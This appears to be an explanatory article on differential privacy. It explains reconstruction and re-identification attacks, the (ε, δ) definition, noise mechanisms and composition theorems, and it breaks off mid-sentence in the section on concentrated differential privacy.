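# Differential privacy: what the epsilon-delta guarantee promises, what it assumes about attackers, and how learning algorithms are made to satisfy it

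## What problem was differential privacy designed to solve?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that compute something from data about people. An algorithm satisfies it if every output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. Statistical agencies and technology companies have since adopted it, and machine-learning researchers train neural networks with algorithms that satisfy it.

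Differential privacy addresses the older problem of how to publish something computed from many people's records, such as a count, a table of averages or a trained model, without exposing anyone in particular. The party that holds the raw records, such as a hospital, a census office or a company, is called the curator. The randomised algorithm that turns the records into a release is the mechanism. An attacker is anyone who reads the release and tries to work out facts about a particular person.

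Ordinary security tools do not solve this problem. Encryption protects a message from anyone other than its sender and receiver, but here the receiver can also be the attacker. An analyst who downloads a hospital's statistics is a legitimate reader, and may also want to know a neighbour's diagnosis. Dwork's review *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* therefore assumes perfect encryption, perfect access control and an honest curator, and examines what still leaks through correct answers to permitted questions.

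### Two counts and a subtraction

Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients answers any counting question that covers at least 500 people. An attacker wants to know whether Novak, the only patient with that name, carries the sickle cell trait. The attacker asks how many patients carry it, and the clinic answers 83. The attacker then asks how many patients not named Novak carry it, and the clinic answers 82, so Novak must carry the trait. The clinic's rule allowed both questions because they covered 1,000 and 999 people. An attacker can do the same without asking anything if the clinic publishes its total every month. If the total rises from 83 to 84 in a month when one patient joined and nothing else changed, the new patient carries the trait.

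The clinic could refuse the second question because it had answered the first. But checking every new question against all the earlier ones is computationally infeasible, and refusing can also reveal information. If the clinic refuses only when the two counts differ, the attacker learns from a refusal that Novak is a carrier. The clinic could instead publish a small random sample of the raw records, which protects nearly everyone but completely exposes the few people in each sample.

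Adding random noise to the answers proved workable, but it too fails if done carelessly. If the clinic draws fresh noise with a standard deviation of 10 for each answer, an attacker who asks the same question 10,000 times and averages the replies gets the count to within about 0.1. Reusing the first answer does not help much, because the attacker can reword the question, and in a rich enough query language no algorithm can always tell whether two questions mean the same thing. *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) describes a worse problem, an attack that never repeats a question.

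### The reconstruction attack

That attack comes from Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003). They reduced the database to n secret bits, one per person, where 1 means the person has a certain condition and 0 means they don't. The attacker may pick any subset of the people and ask how many 1s it contains. The curator may distort each answer in any way, as long as the error never exceeds some bound E.

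The attacker asks about all 2ⁿ subsets, then checks each of the 2ⁿ possible databases and discards every one that differs from at least one answer by more than E. Any remaining database can serve as the guess. At least one always remains, because the true database is never more than E away from the curator's answers.

Any surviving candidate is close to the truth. The people whose true bit is 0 form one of the subsets the attacker asked about, even though the attacker does not know which one. Their true count is 0, so the curator's answer was at most E. A surviving candidate's count can exceed that answer by at most another E, so it has at most 2E wrong 1s. The same argument for the people whose true bit is 1 gives at most 2E wrong 0s, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people in total. In a database of 10,000 people, a curator who keeps every answer within 24 of the truth therefore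 reveals at least 9,904 of the bits. The only defence against this attacker is error that grows in proportion to n, which makes the answers nearly useless.

An attacker cannot ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also gave an attack that a real computer can run. The attacker asks somewhat more than n questions about random subsets (n times a logarithmic factor), uses linear programming to find fractional values that fit all the answers, and rounds each value to 0 or 1. The attack succeeds whenever the errors are well below √n.

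The threshold matters because √n is also the size of ordinary sampling error. If the 10,000 people are a random sample from a large population, sampling alone shifts any count by an amount on the order of 100. Noise well below that would barely affect a statistician's results, so a curator would like to add only that much, but it is too little to prevent the attack. Later researchers strengthened the attack so that, by Dwork's account, about n questions are enough even if more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong, provided the rest have errors well below √n.

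This ruled out the "noisy table" that, Dwork reports, had often been requested by research statisticians, who like to look at the data. Such a table would be a single published file, with slight noise added, from which anyone could later compute accurate answers to questions nobody had thought of yet. An honest analyst may want only three numbers from it, but an attacker can download the file and compute all the other answers too, which together reveal people's data. A curator therefore has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones.

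### Why removing names does not help

Many data holders published individual records with the names removed. This protects people only if an attacker cannot use the remaining columns to identify them, which depends on the attacker's auxiliary information, meaning anything the attacker knows from sources other than the release.

Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, showed that a voter list could be used to find a named person's records in supposedly anonymous medical data. The Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which bought health insurance for state employees, held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred attributes for each medical encounter. Believing the data anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. The records still contained ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge,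 which had the same three fields next to each voter's name and address. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list shared his birth date, three of those were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, which allowed Sweeney to find his medical records. Sweeney had earlier estimated from 1990 census figures that the same three facts were likely to single out 87% of the US population.

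Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, coarsens the columns an attacker could match until at least k people share each combination of values in them. It works only if the data holder knows in advance which columns those are, an assumption she states.

Some data has no such list of columns. In 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. A single rating of a popular film identifies nobody, but *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a combination of ratings can. Eight ratings with rough dates singled out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to fourteen days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. People can reveal that much by chatting about films at work. The curator cannot know what each attacker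 has overheard, so a protection that depends on guessing it is weak.

### Randomised response

Survey researchers used noise to protect people decades before differential privacy. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner wanted honest answers to questions that people tend to evade. He proposed giving each interviewer a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and reports only whether it points to his or her own group. Statistically, this is the same as giving the true answer with probability p and the false one otherwise. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme this way, with the truth told two times out of three.

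The population rate comes back out with a little algebra. Let π be the share of people whose true answer is yes, and λ the share who say yes. Two thirds of the first group say yes, and so does one third of everybody else:

λ = (2/3)π + (1/3)(1 − π) = 1/3 + π/3, and therefore π = 3λ − 1.

If 3,000 people take part and 1,200 say yes, λ is 0.4 and the estimate of π is 0.2. The counts match this estimate, since 600 people whose true answer is yes would produce about 400 yeses and the other 2,400 would produce about 800.

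So two out of three people who said yes had nothing to confess. People are twice as likely to say yes if it is true of them than if it is not, and one answer can change the interviewer's odds by at most a factor of two, whatever the interviewer already knew. The parameter ε in differential privacy measures this kind of factor on a logarithmic scale.

Randomising the answers makes the estimate less precise. By Warner's variance formula, the estimate of 20% in this example has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points if the same 3,000 people answered directly and honestly. The randomised survey would need about 13.5 times as many respondents to match that precision.

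Warner defended randomised surveys because people do not always answer direct questions honestly. One of his comparisons uses a sample of 1,000, a true rate of 60%, and a direct survey in which three in ten members of the sensitive group deny belonging to it. A randomised survey with p = 0.7 then has about a twentieth of the direct survey's mean squared error. The comparison assumes that everyone answers as the spinner directs, which Warner left for experiments to test.

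### Who adds the noise

Warner's respondents did not have to trust the interviewer, because they never disclosed their true answers. This is now called the local model, in which each person randomises their own data before sending it. In the central model, people give their true data to a trusted curator, who adds noise to the results before releasing them.

The central model is far more accurate than the local model. For the same factor of two, a curator who holds all 3,000 true answers can publish the number of yeses with noise whose standard deviation is about 2, by the formula that Dwork and Smith give for a simple count. Warner's scheme adds noise with a standard deviation of about 77 to the same count. With three million people, the curator's noise is still about 2, while the noise from Warner's scheme grows to about 2,400. That is less than a tenth of a percent of three million, so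 the local model can suit an organisation with very many users and a simple question. The central model requires people to trust the curator, who holds all the raw records in one place and might misuse them, lose them or have to surrender them.

Both models are in use. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) name the US Census Bureau's OnTheMap, a mapping and reporting tool, as the first large public implementation of a variant of differential privacy. Their examples of the local model are systems that gather statistics from web browsers and learn trending behaviours.

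### From 2003 to the 2006 definition

Dwork and Smith date the start of the work to the summer of 2002, when they had the Census Bureau in mind as the curator. Dinur and Nissim presented their attack in June 2003. At the same conference, Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Ramakrishnan Srikant proposed a definition of privacy for data that people randomise themselves. Their definition bounded the worst-case change in what an attacker believes about a person, whereas earlier measures had averaged over outcomes and so could miss complete but rare breaches.

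The practical version of the reconstruction attack needs at least about n questions, and an analyst will never ask that many of a database with hundreds of millions of rows. Dwork and Nissim's 2004 paper, *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, showed that a curator who stops after T questions, with T sufficiently far below n, can protect everyone with noise that grows roughly as √T, which is less than the sampling error. The result concerns very large databases. The proof also multiplies the noise by a power of log n, and with the exponent the paper suggests, this factor is in the thousands for a million records.

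Their test of privacy assumed that the attacker knew every row of the database but one. For any yes-or-no fact about the remaining person, the database's answers should almost never shift the attacker's log-odds by more than a small amount. A 2005 paper by Avrim Blum, Dwork, McSherry and Nissim then showed that many learning algorithms can run on noisy sums alone.

In their 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues stopped tracking an attacker's beliefs and instead compared how a mechanism behaves on two databases that differ in one person's row. For every output, the two probabilities must lie within a factor of e to the ε of each other. They first called this ε-indistinguishability; Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", according to the blog post *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015). The paper also showed that a curator could protect any numerical function, not only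 sums, by scaling the noise to the most that one person can change the function's value.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) explains why no useful database can meet this goal. For example, someone who knows that a man is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman will learn his height from a table of average heights, even if he never gave his data to anyone. A curator can still limit the extra risk a person takes by joining the database, and ε bounds that extra risk.

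## What exactly does an (ε, δ) guarantee promise?

The 2006 definition had a single parameter, ε. The most widely used version has a second one, δ, which Dwork and four co-authors added in another paper of the same year. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

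Neighbouring datasets differ in the data of one unit, which until the end of this section is one person's record. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy if δ is 0 and approximate differential privacy otherwise.

### Reading the inequality

S can be any set of outputs. If a clinic publishes noisy statistics, S could contain every release that would lead an insurer to turn Novak down. Suppose that δ is 0, e^ε is 2, and such a release has a 5% chance of appearing when Novak's record is absent. If the record is included, the chance is at most 10%. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the chance is at least 2.5%. The curator does not need to know what the insurer is looking for, because the bound holds for every S.

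The guarantee must also hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones the curator will never have. A mechanism fails the definition if it protects ordinary patients but exposes a 110-year-old in some hypothetical clinic.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random draws, often called its coins. The dataset is fixed, so neither an attacker's ignorance of it nor the randomness in who was sampled counts as protection. Suppose the clinic publishes its exact count of carriers, which is 83 with Novak's record and 82 without it. The output "83" then has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, so the inequality fails for every δ below 1, even if nobody outside the clinic could have guessed the number.

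Every deterministic mechanism whose output depends on its data fails in this way. If it gives different outputs on two datasets, then changing the first dataset into the second one record at a time must change the output at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbours, and some output has probability 1 on one of them and 0 on the other.

For small ε, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 10.5%. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, at ε = 5 it is 148, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) explains that the exponential form is convenient because when two factors multiply, their εs add.

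### Checking it on randomised response

In the version of Warner's survey where people tell the truth two times out of three, people whose true answer is yes are twice as likely to say yes as people whose true answer is no, so the ratio is 2. For the answer no, the ratio is 1/2. The other two sets of answers are trivial, because "yes or no" has probability 1 for everyone and the empty set has probability 0. So the survey satisfies pure differential privacy with e^ε = 2, or ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

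The same bound holds for the full list of 3,000 replies the interviewer collects. The probability of any such list is a product with one factor per person. If two datasets differ only in Novak's true answer, the other 2,999 factors are the same for both and cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving 2 or 1/2.

A survey can reach any other ε by changing how often people tell the truth. Dwork and colleagues give the required probability of a truthful answer as e^ε/(e^ε + 1). People tell the truth 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 99.3% of the time at ε = 5.

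### A property of the algorithm

Nobody can tell from a published figure whether the release was differentially private. A clinic that publishes "83 carriers" may have printed the exact count, or it may have added random noise that happened to be zero. Only the noisy release is private, because with noise "83" would have been almost as likely if the true count were 82. Dwork and Smith conclude that, for privacy, there is no such thing as a good or a bad output.

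The terms "differentially private table" and "differentially private model" are shorthand for a table or model produced by a differentially private algorithm, so checking the claim means examining the algorithm. The same applies when an analyst asks a curator a series of questions. The output is then the whole transcript, and the inequality must hold for every strategy the analyst might use to choose the next question.

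### Why closeness is measured by a ratio

A simpler definition would require only that the two probabilities differ by at most some small amount η for every set S. The largest such difference between two distributions is their total variation distance, a standard measure in statistics and cryptography. Bounding this distance is not enough to protect privacy, as *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows with a mechanism that picks one of the n people at random and publishes that person's full record and its position in the database.

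If two databases differ only in Novak's record, the mechanism behaves differently on them only when it picks Novak, which happens with probability 1/n. The total variation distance is therefore at most 1/n. With 10,000 people this is only 0.0001, even though every run exposes somebody completely.

Tightening the threshold does not help. Vadhan shows that there is no useful setting of η, by considering what happens on each side of 1/(2n):

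- If η is at most 1/(2n), replacing all n records one at a time changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/2 in total. At least half of the time, then, the mechanism gives an answer that does not depend on the data at all, so it is useless.
- If η is 1/(2n) or more, a mechanism that publishes a random person's record half of the time, and nothing otherwise, passes the test.

Bounding the ratio avoids both problems. The output "Novak's record, carrier" has probability 1/n if the database contains that record and 0 if it does not, so no finite ε can bound the ratio. Useful statistics are still possible because the allowed factors multiply from person to person. With 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, replacing everybody may change a probability by a factor of up to e^1000, so a mechanism's output can differ greatly between two populations while depending very little on any one person.

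### What δ lets through

Approximate differential privacy restores a small part of the additive test through δ. Bounding total variation distance by η is the same as (0, η)-differential privacy (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025, *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*). The mechanism that publishes a random record from a dataset of n people therefore satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. This is why δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

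An (ε, δ) guarantee allows some outputs to be more than e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, as long as the amounts by which their probabilities exceed that limit add up to no more than δ. A mechanism could use up this allowance by publishing the entire database with probability δ, so Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure. A mechanism that adds noise drawn from a bell curve could use it up harmlessly, because such noise breaks any fixed ratio only far out in the tails, often by a small margin. Both mechanisms can have the same δ, so a reader cannot tell from δ which kind of failure to expect.

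When δ is above 0, the inequality must also cover sets of outputs. Under pure differential privacy, checking each single output is enough, since the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Vadhan gives an example where this check fails, in which δ is one in a million and a mechanism publishes the whole database together with a random number from 1 to 1,000,000. Each output has a probability of one in a million, so the mechanism passes a check made one output at a time. But the set of all million outputs that contain D has probability 1 under D and 0 under D′.

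The proper definition does imply a similar guarantee about single outputs, with slightly worse numbers. An argument like Kasiviswanathan and Smith's shows that when ε = ln 2, the ratio of an output's probabilities on two neighboring datasets lies between 1/4 and 4, except with probability at most 4δ.

### Post-processing

Once a mechanism has released its output, nothing that anyone does with that output can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the data. The proof is short. Let g be any fixed function that someone applies to the output, and let S be a set of possible results of g. Let T be the set of all outputs of M that g turns into a member of S. Then g(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in T, and so

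Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If g itself uses random numbers, the same argument works for each possible value of those numbers, and averaging over them preserves the inequality.

The middle step relies on the definition covering every set T. A definition that checked only single outputs would not be preserved under post-processing, because in Vadhan's example an attacker could delete the random number and keep the database.

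A clinic can publish a noisy count of −3 as 0, or round 82.7 to 83, without weakening the guarantee. The bound also holds if an attacker combines the release with a voter list or a database created later. It would not cover the release if the clinic looked at the true count again to decide whether to round up or down, because that decision uses the data a second time.

### Groups of people

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but a family of four may all be patients at the same clinic. To bound the effect of removing all four, remove them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. For two people, with D₀ the full dataset and D₁ and D₂ the datasets after one and two removals,

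Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Changing k people's records one at a time gives a factor of e^(kε), so under pure differential privacy a group of k people has a guarantee of kε. For a family of four, the factor is about 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and about 55 at ε = 1.

The δ term grows faster. After k steps it is δ multiplied by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 31 times δ for a family of four and about 0.013 for ten people. For fifteen people it is above 1, so every mechanism satisfies the inequality, because no probability exceeds 1. Vadhan puts the limit at about ln(1/δ)/ε people, which is roughly 14 here. Pure differential privacy has no such limit, although e^(kε) soon becomes too large to be reassuring.

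The guarantee must weaken as the group gets larger. If it were equally strong for groups of every size, the mechanism would have to give nearly the same answers about a clinic full of carriers as about a clinic with none.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

There are two common ways to define neighbours. Under the add-or-remove relation, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one relation, both datasets have the same size and one record has different contents. Dwork and colleagues used replace-one in 2006 and changed to add-or-remove in the 2016 version of their paper.

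Replacing a record takes two steps, removing it and adding another. A mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 0 under add-or-remove therefore has at most ε = 2 under replace-one. The probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 depending on whether Novak's record is in the database, but in general it can differ by a factor of up to 7.4 depending on whether that record lists Novak as a carrier.

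The conversion does not work in the other direction. A mechanism that publishes the exact number of records has ε = 0 under replace-one, since replacing a record doesn't change that number, but it has no finite ε under add-or-remove. Replace-one treats the size of the dataset as public knowledge. Vadhan considers the difference minor, because a curator can always publish a noisy count of the records first. But the difference matters when membership itself is secret, as in a register of HIV patients.

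Replace-one suits the local model because participation is visible and only the answer is secret, as with Warner's interviewer. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes it as the typical choice there. The same work lists narrower relations, in which neighbours differ in one attribute of a record or even one bit. These make ε look smaller than it would for a whole record. If a record has 20 attributes and the guarantee is ε = 0.5 for each, applying it twenty times, once per attribute, gives only ε = 10 for the record.

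### The unit of privacy

Many datasets hold several records about the same person, so the curator has to decide what counts as the "one unit" in the definition. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses taxi trips as an example. If the unit is a person, the release hides whether someone took any taxis at all. If the unit is a trip, it hides each trip but may reveal roughly how many the person took. Using a user account as the unit gives a level of protection between these two, but it protects no more than using a trip if someone opens a new account for every ride.

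If nobody takes more than 10 trips, a curator who protects each trip rather than each person can publish the same statistics at the same ε with a tenth of the noise. The promise is weaker, though, because a guarantee of ε = 1 per trip gives only ε = 10 for someone with 10 trips, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to about 22,000. The same problem would arise with film ratings like those Netflix published, because hiding any one rating does not hide that a subscriber loves westerns. Research on machine learning usually takes a single record as the unit of protection, as Kulynych and colleagues do.

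Time can also be part of the unit. According to the list of real deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*, Apple collects newly popular words from keyboards in the local model with ε = 16 per user per day. For everything a user contributes over 30 days, the definition by itself guarantees only ε = 480. Readers can therefore learn very little from an ε published without its unit. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that real deployments often do not fully disclose their guarantees.

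Protecting whole persons is the most cautious choice, but it is harder to carry out because the curator usually has to cap how many records each person contributes, which requires knowing which records belong to the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that this means attaching stable identifiers, such as email addresses or device IDs, to data that might otherwise have none. The cap can also leak information. If the curator sets it at 10 after seeing that the busiest passenger took 10 trips, the cap depends on that passenger's data, and the guarantee does not cover it unless the curator treats choosing the cap as part of the mechanism.

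## How much noise does the guarantee require, and how does it add up over many releases?

Once a curator has fixed ε, δ and the unit of privacy, the amount of noise depends on how far one unit's data can move the published value. The largest possible change is the sensitivity of the calculation f, written Δ:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbouring datasets D and D′.

Like the guarantee itself, the maximum covers datasets the curator will never have.

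### Sensitivity of a count, a sum and a mean

A count has sensitivity 1, because one patient can change it by at most 1, however large the clinic is.

A sum has finite sensitivity only if its terms are bounded. If the clinic publishes the total of its patients' yearly bills, one new patient could raise the total by any amount. The curator can cap each bill at, say, $10,000, which makes the sensitivity $10,000. With that cap, a patient with a $60,000 bill makes the total $50,000 too low. A lower cap would require less noise but lower the total further.

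The mean of 1,000 capped bills has a sensitivity of $10 under the replace-one relation, because changing one bill moves the total by at most $10,000 and the curator divides by 1,000. Under add-or-remove, the mean has a much larger sensitivity, because the definition also covers tiny datasets. If a clinic's only patient has a bill of $0 and a second arrives with a bill of $10,000, the mean rises by $5,000. Curators can avoid this problem by publishing a noisy total and a noisy count, then dividing the total by the count, which is post-processing.

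### The Laplace mechanism

Dwork and colleagues' 2006 paper protects a number by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The probability density of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|/Δ), and the standard deviation is √2·Δ/ε.

The proof that this satisfies pure differential privacy takes one line. For any output y, the ratio of its densities under D and D′ is

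exp(ε(|y − f(D′)| − |y − f(D)|)/Δ) ≤ exp(ε|f(D) − f(D′)|/Δ) ≤ e^ε.

The first inequality holds because the distances from y to two points cannot differ by more than the distance between those points. The second holds because Δ is the largest possible change in f. The bound applies at every y, so it also applies to every set of outputs.

The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−εt/Δ), which is 5% when t is about 3Δ/ε. For a count at ε = 1, 95% of answers therefore fall within about 3 of the truth, so a clinic with 83 carriers would usually publish a number between 80 and 86. At ε = 0.1 the margin is about 30, and the clinic could easily publish 55 or 110. That much error makes the count useless to a clinic with 1,000 patients, but it hardly matters to a health agency that counts 83,000 carriers among a million people.

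This noise also protects against the subtraction that exposed Novak. If the clinic answers each question at ε = 0.1, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 20, which hides a true difference of 1.

If a release contains several numbers, the sensitivity is the largest total change one person can cause across them. In a table of patients by age group, each patient appears in one cell. Adding a patient changes the counts by a total of 1, so noise of scale 1/ε in each cell is enough, however many cells there are. If the clinic instead publishes 100 counts and one patient could be in all of them, the sensitivity is 100 and each count needs 100 times as much noise.

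### The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. It cannot satisfy pure differential privacy.

The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets. Laplace noise keeps this loss between −ε and ε. If the clinic instead adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a count that is 83 with Novak's record and 82 without it, the privacy loss of a published value y is (y − 82.5)/σ², which has no upper limit. With σ = 5, the loss exceeds 1 when y is above 107.5. That is 4.9 standard deviations above 83, so it happens less than once in a million runs. A small positive δ allows for these rare outputs.

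The classical formula for the noise, from Dwork and Aaron Roth's 2014 textbook, is

σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, for ε up to 1.

For several numbers at once, Δ here is the straight-line distance between the two lists of true values, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A patient who appears in all 100 counts makes this distance 10, whereas the Laplace mechanism uses the total change, which is 100. For a single count, Gaussian noise must be larger than Laplace noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, its standard deviation σ must be at least about 4.2, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise. For 100 counts at the same total ε, the standard deviation on each count is 42 with Gaussian noise and 141 with Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is smaller from about nine counts upward.

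The classical formula gives 5.3 where 4.2 is enough because its proof uses a condition stricter than the definition. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found the exact condition. Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε·Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. A computer can find the smallest σ that satisfies this in a few steps. In their experiments, it removed at least a third of the variance that the classical formula requires.

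A more serious problem is that the classical formula adds too little noise at large ε. It shrinks σ in proportion to 1/ε, but Balle and Wang proved that, for any practical δ, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks much more slowly. The average privacy loss of Gaussian noise is Δ²/2σ², so under the formula it grows like ε² and eventually exceeds ε. For δ = 10⁻⁶ this happens at about ε = 56, but the guarantee fails well before then. By the exact condition, the formula's noise gives a true δ of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 10, almost twice the stated value, and about 160 times the stated value at ε = 20.

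Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found a dozen papers that used the classical formula, or its 2006 predecessor, at settings where it does not give the claimed guarantee. The exact condition works for every ε, so nobody needs the classical formula at large ε.

### Choosing among options

Noise cannot be added directly to an output that is a choice. Suppose the clinic asks patients which day suits them for a vaccination session, and 40 say Monday, 35 say Tuesday and 10 say Friday. Always publishing the true winner would violate the definition, because one vote can decide a close contest.

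Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar's exponential mechanism, from 2007, picks an option at random but strongly favours good ones. The curator gives each option r a score u(D, r), here its number of votes, and picks r with probability proportional to

exp(ε·u(D, r)/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one person can change any option's score. Changing one person's data multiplies each option's weight by at most e^(ε/2). It also changes the total of all the weights, by which the curator divides, by at most the same factor. The two factors multiply to e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy.

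At ε = 1, the clinic picks Monday 92% of the time and Tuesday nearly all the rest. At ε = 0.1, it picks Monday about 50% of the time, Tuesday about 39% and Friday about 11%.

The mechanism stays accurate even with many options. Among m options, the chance of picking one that scores at least s below the best is at most m·e^(−εs/(2Δ)). With 1,000 options and ε = 1, the choice is within 20 votes of the top option at least 95% of the time. With a million options, that margin grows only to 34 votes. A curator can therefore search very many candidates, such as possible settings of a model, although computing a score for each one may take too long.

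### Basic composition

Each of these mechanisms protects a single release, but an attacker can still average the noise away by repeating a question. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss over several releases.

The simplest composition rule, basic composition, adds the parameters. If one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). For δ = 0, this is because the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of two probabilities, so the ratio of the pair's probabilities under two neighboring datasets is at most e^(ε₁) times e^(ε₂). The rule still holds if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. By this rule, answering the same question 10,000 times at ε = 0.1 gives a total ε of 1,000, which amounts to no protection.

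Curators therefore often set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when they reach it. They can divide it unevenly, giving more accurate answers to the questions they consider important. Composition also covers releases by organisations that never consult each other. If a hospital and an insurer each publish statistics at ε = 1 about the same patients, the two releases together have an ε of at most 2.

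For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 10. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that this bound cannot be improved while δ stays at 0. If Novak is included in all 100 counts, some sets of answers are e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely with the record as without it. But these answers occur only if all 100 noise values are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

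### Advanced composition

Allowing a small δ removes such improbable cases from the calculation. For example, in randomised response at ε = 0.1, the privacy loss of one reply is +0.1 if the answer is truthful, which has a probability of 52.5%, and −0.1 otherwise, so it averages only 0.005. If someone answers 100 such questions, each independently randomised, the total loss averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are truthful.

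In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem. If k mechanisms each satisfy (ε, δ), then for any δ′ above 0 they jointly satisfy differential privacy with δ parameter kδ + δ′ and

ε_total = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for the spread of the random walk, and the second for its drift. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, for a total of about 6.3.

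Later proofs lowered this figure. Steinke replaces the drift term with kε²/2, which gives 5.8. In 2015 Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath found the best possible bound for k mechanisms when only their ε and δ are known. Their formula gives about 4.8 for the 100 queries at a δ of 10⁻⁶.

Basic composition sometimes gives a smaller bound than advanced composition. At ε = 0.1 per query and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the 2010 advanced composition formula gives the smaller bound only from about 35 queries onward. At ε = 1 per query it never does, because its drift term alone exceeds the basic bound of k. A curator may use whichever bound is smaller.

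For a fixed total budget, the noise needed to answer k queries grows in proportion to k under basic composition, but only as √k under advanced composition. Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Vadhan proved in 2014 that, if k is large enough and δ is well below 1/n, the errors in any (ε, δ)-differentially private answers to k averages must, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as √k. The proof shows that more accurate answers would correlate so strongly with individual records that an attacker could tell who was in the data.

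### Concentrated and Rényi differential privacy

Advanced composition can greatly overstate the total privacy loss from Gaussian noise. Suppose the clinic answers the same 100 counting questions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 14.1, the same as that of Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. Each answer satisfies (0.34, 10⁻⁸)-differential privacy. Even with Steinke's improved drift term, advanced composition gives a total ε of about 24 for the 100 answers, at a total δ of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Most of this ε is an artefact of reducing each answer to a single (ε, δ) pair, which discards how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows.

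Dwork and Rothblum addressed this with concentrated differential privacy. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, gave the version that became standard, zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. It measures how far apart two output distributions P and Q are by their Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(Y)/Q(Y))^(α−1)],

where E is the average over outputs Y drawn from P. The larger α is, the more weight the average gives to rare outputs with very high ratios. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every α above 1, the divergence is at most ρα. In effect, large privacy losses must be at least as rare as they would be for Gaussian noise, whose loss has mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

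The rules for working with ρ are simple:

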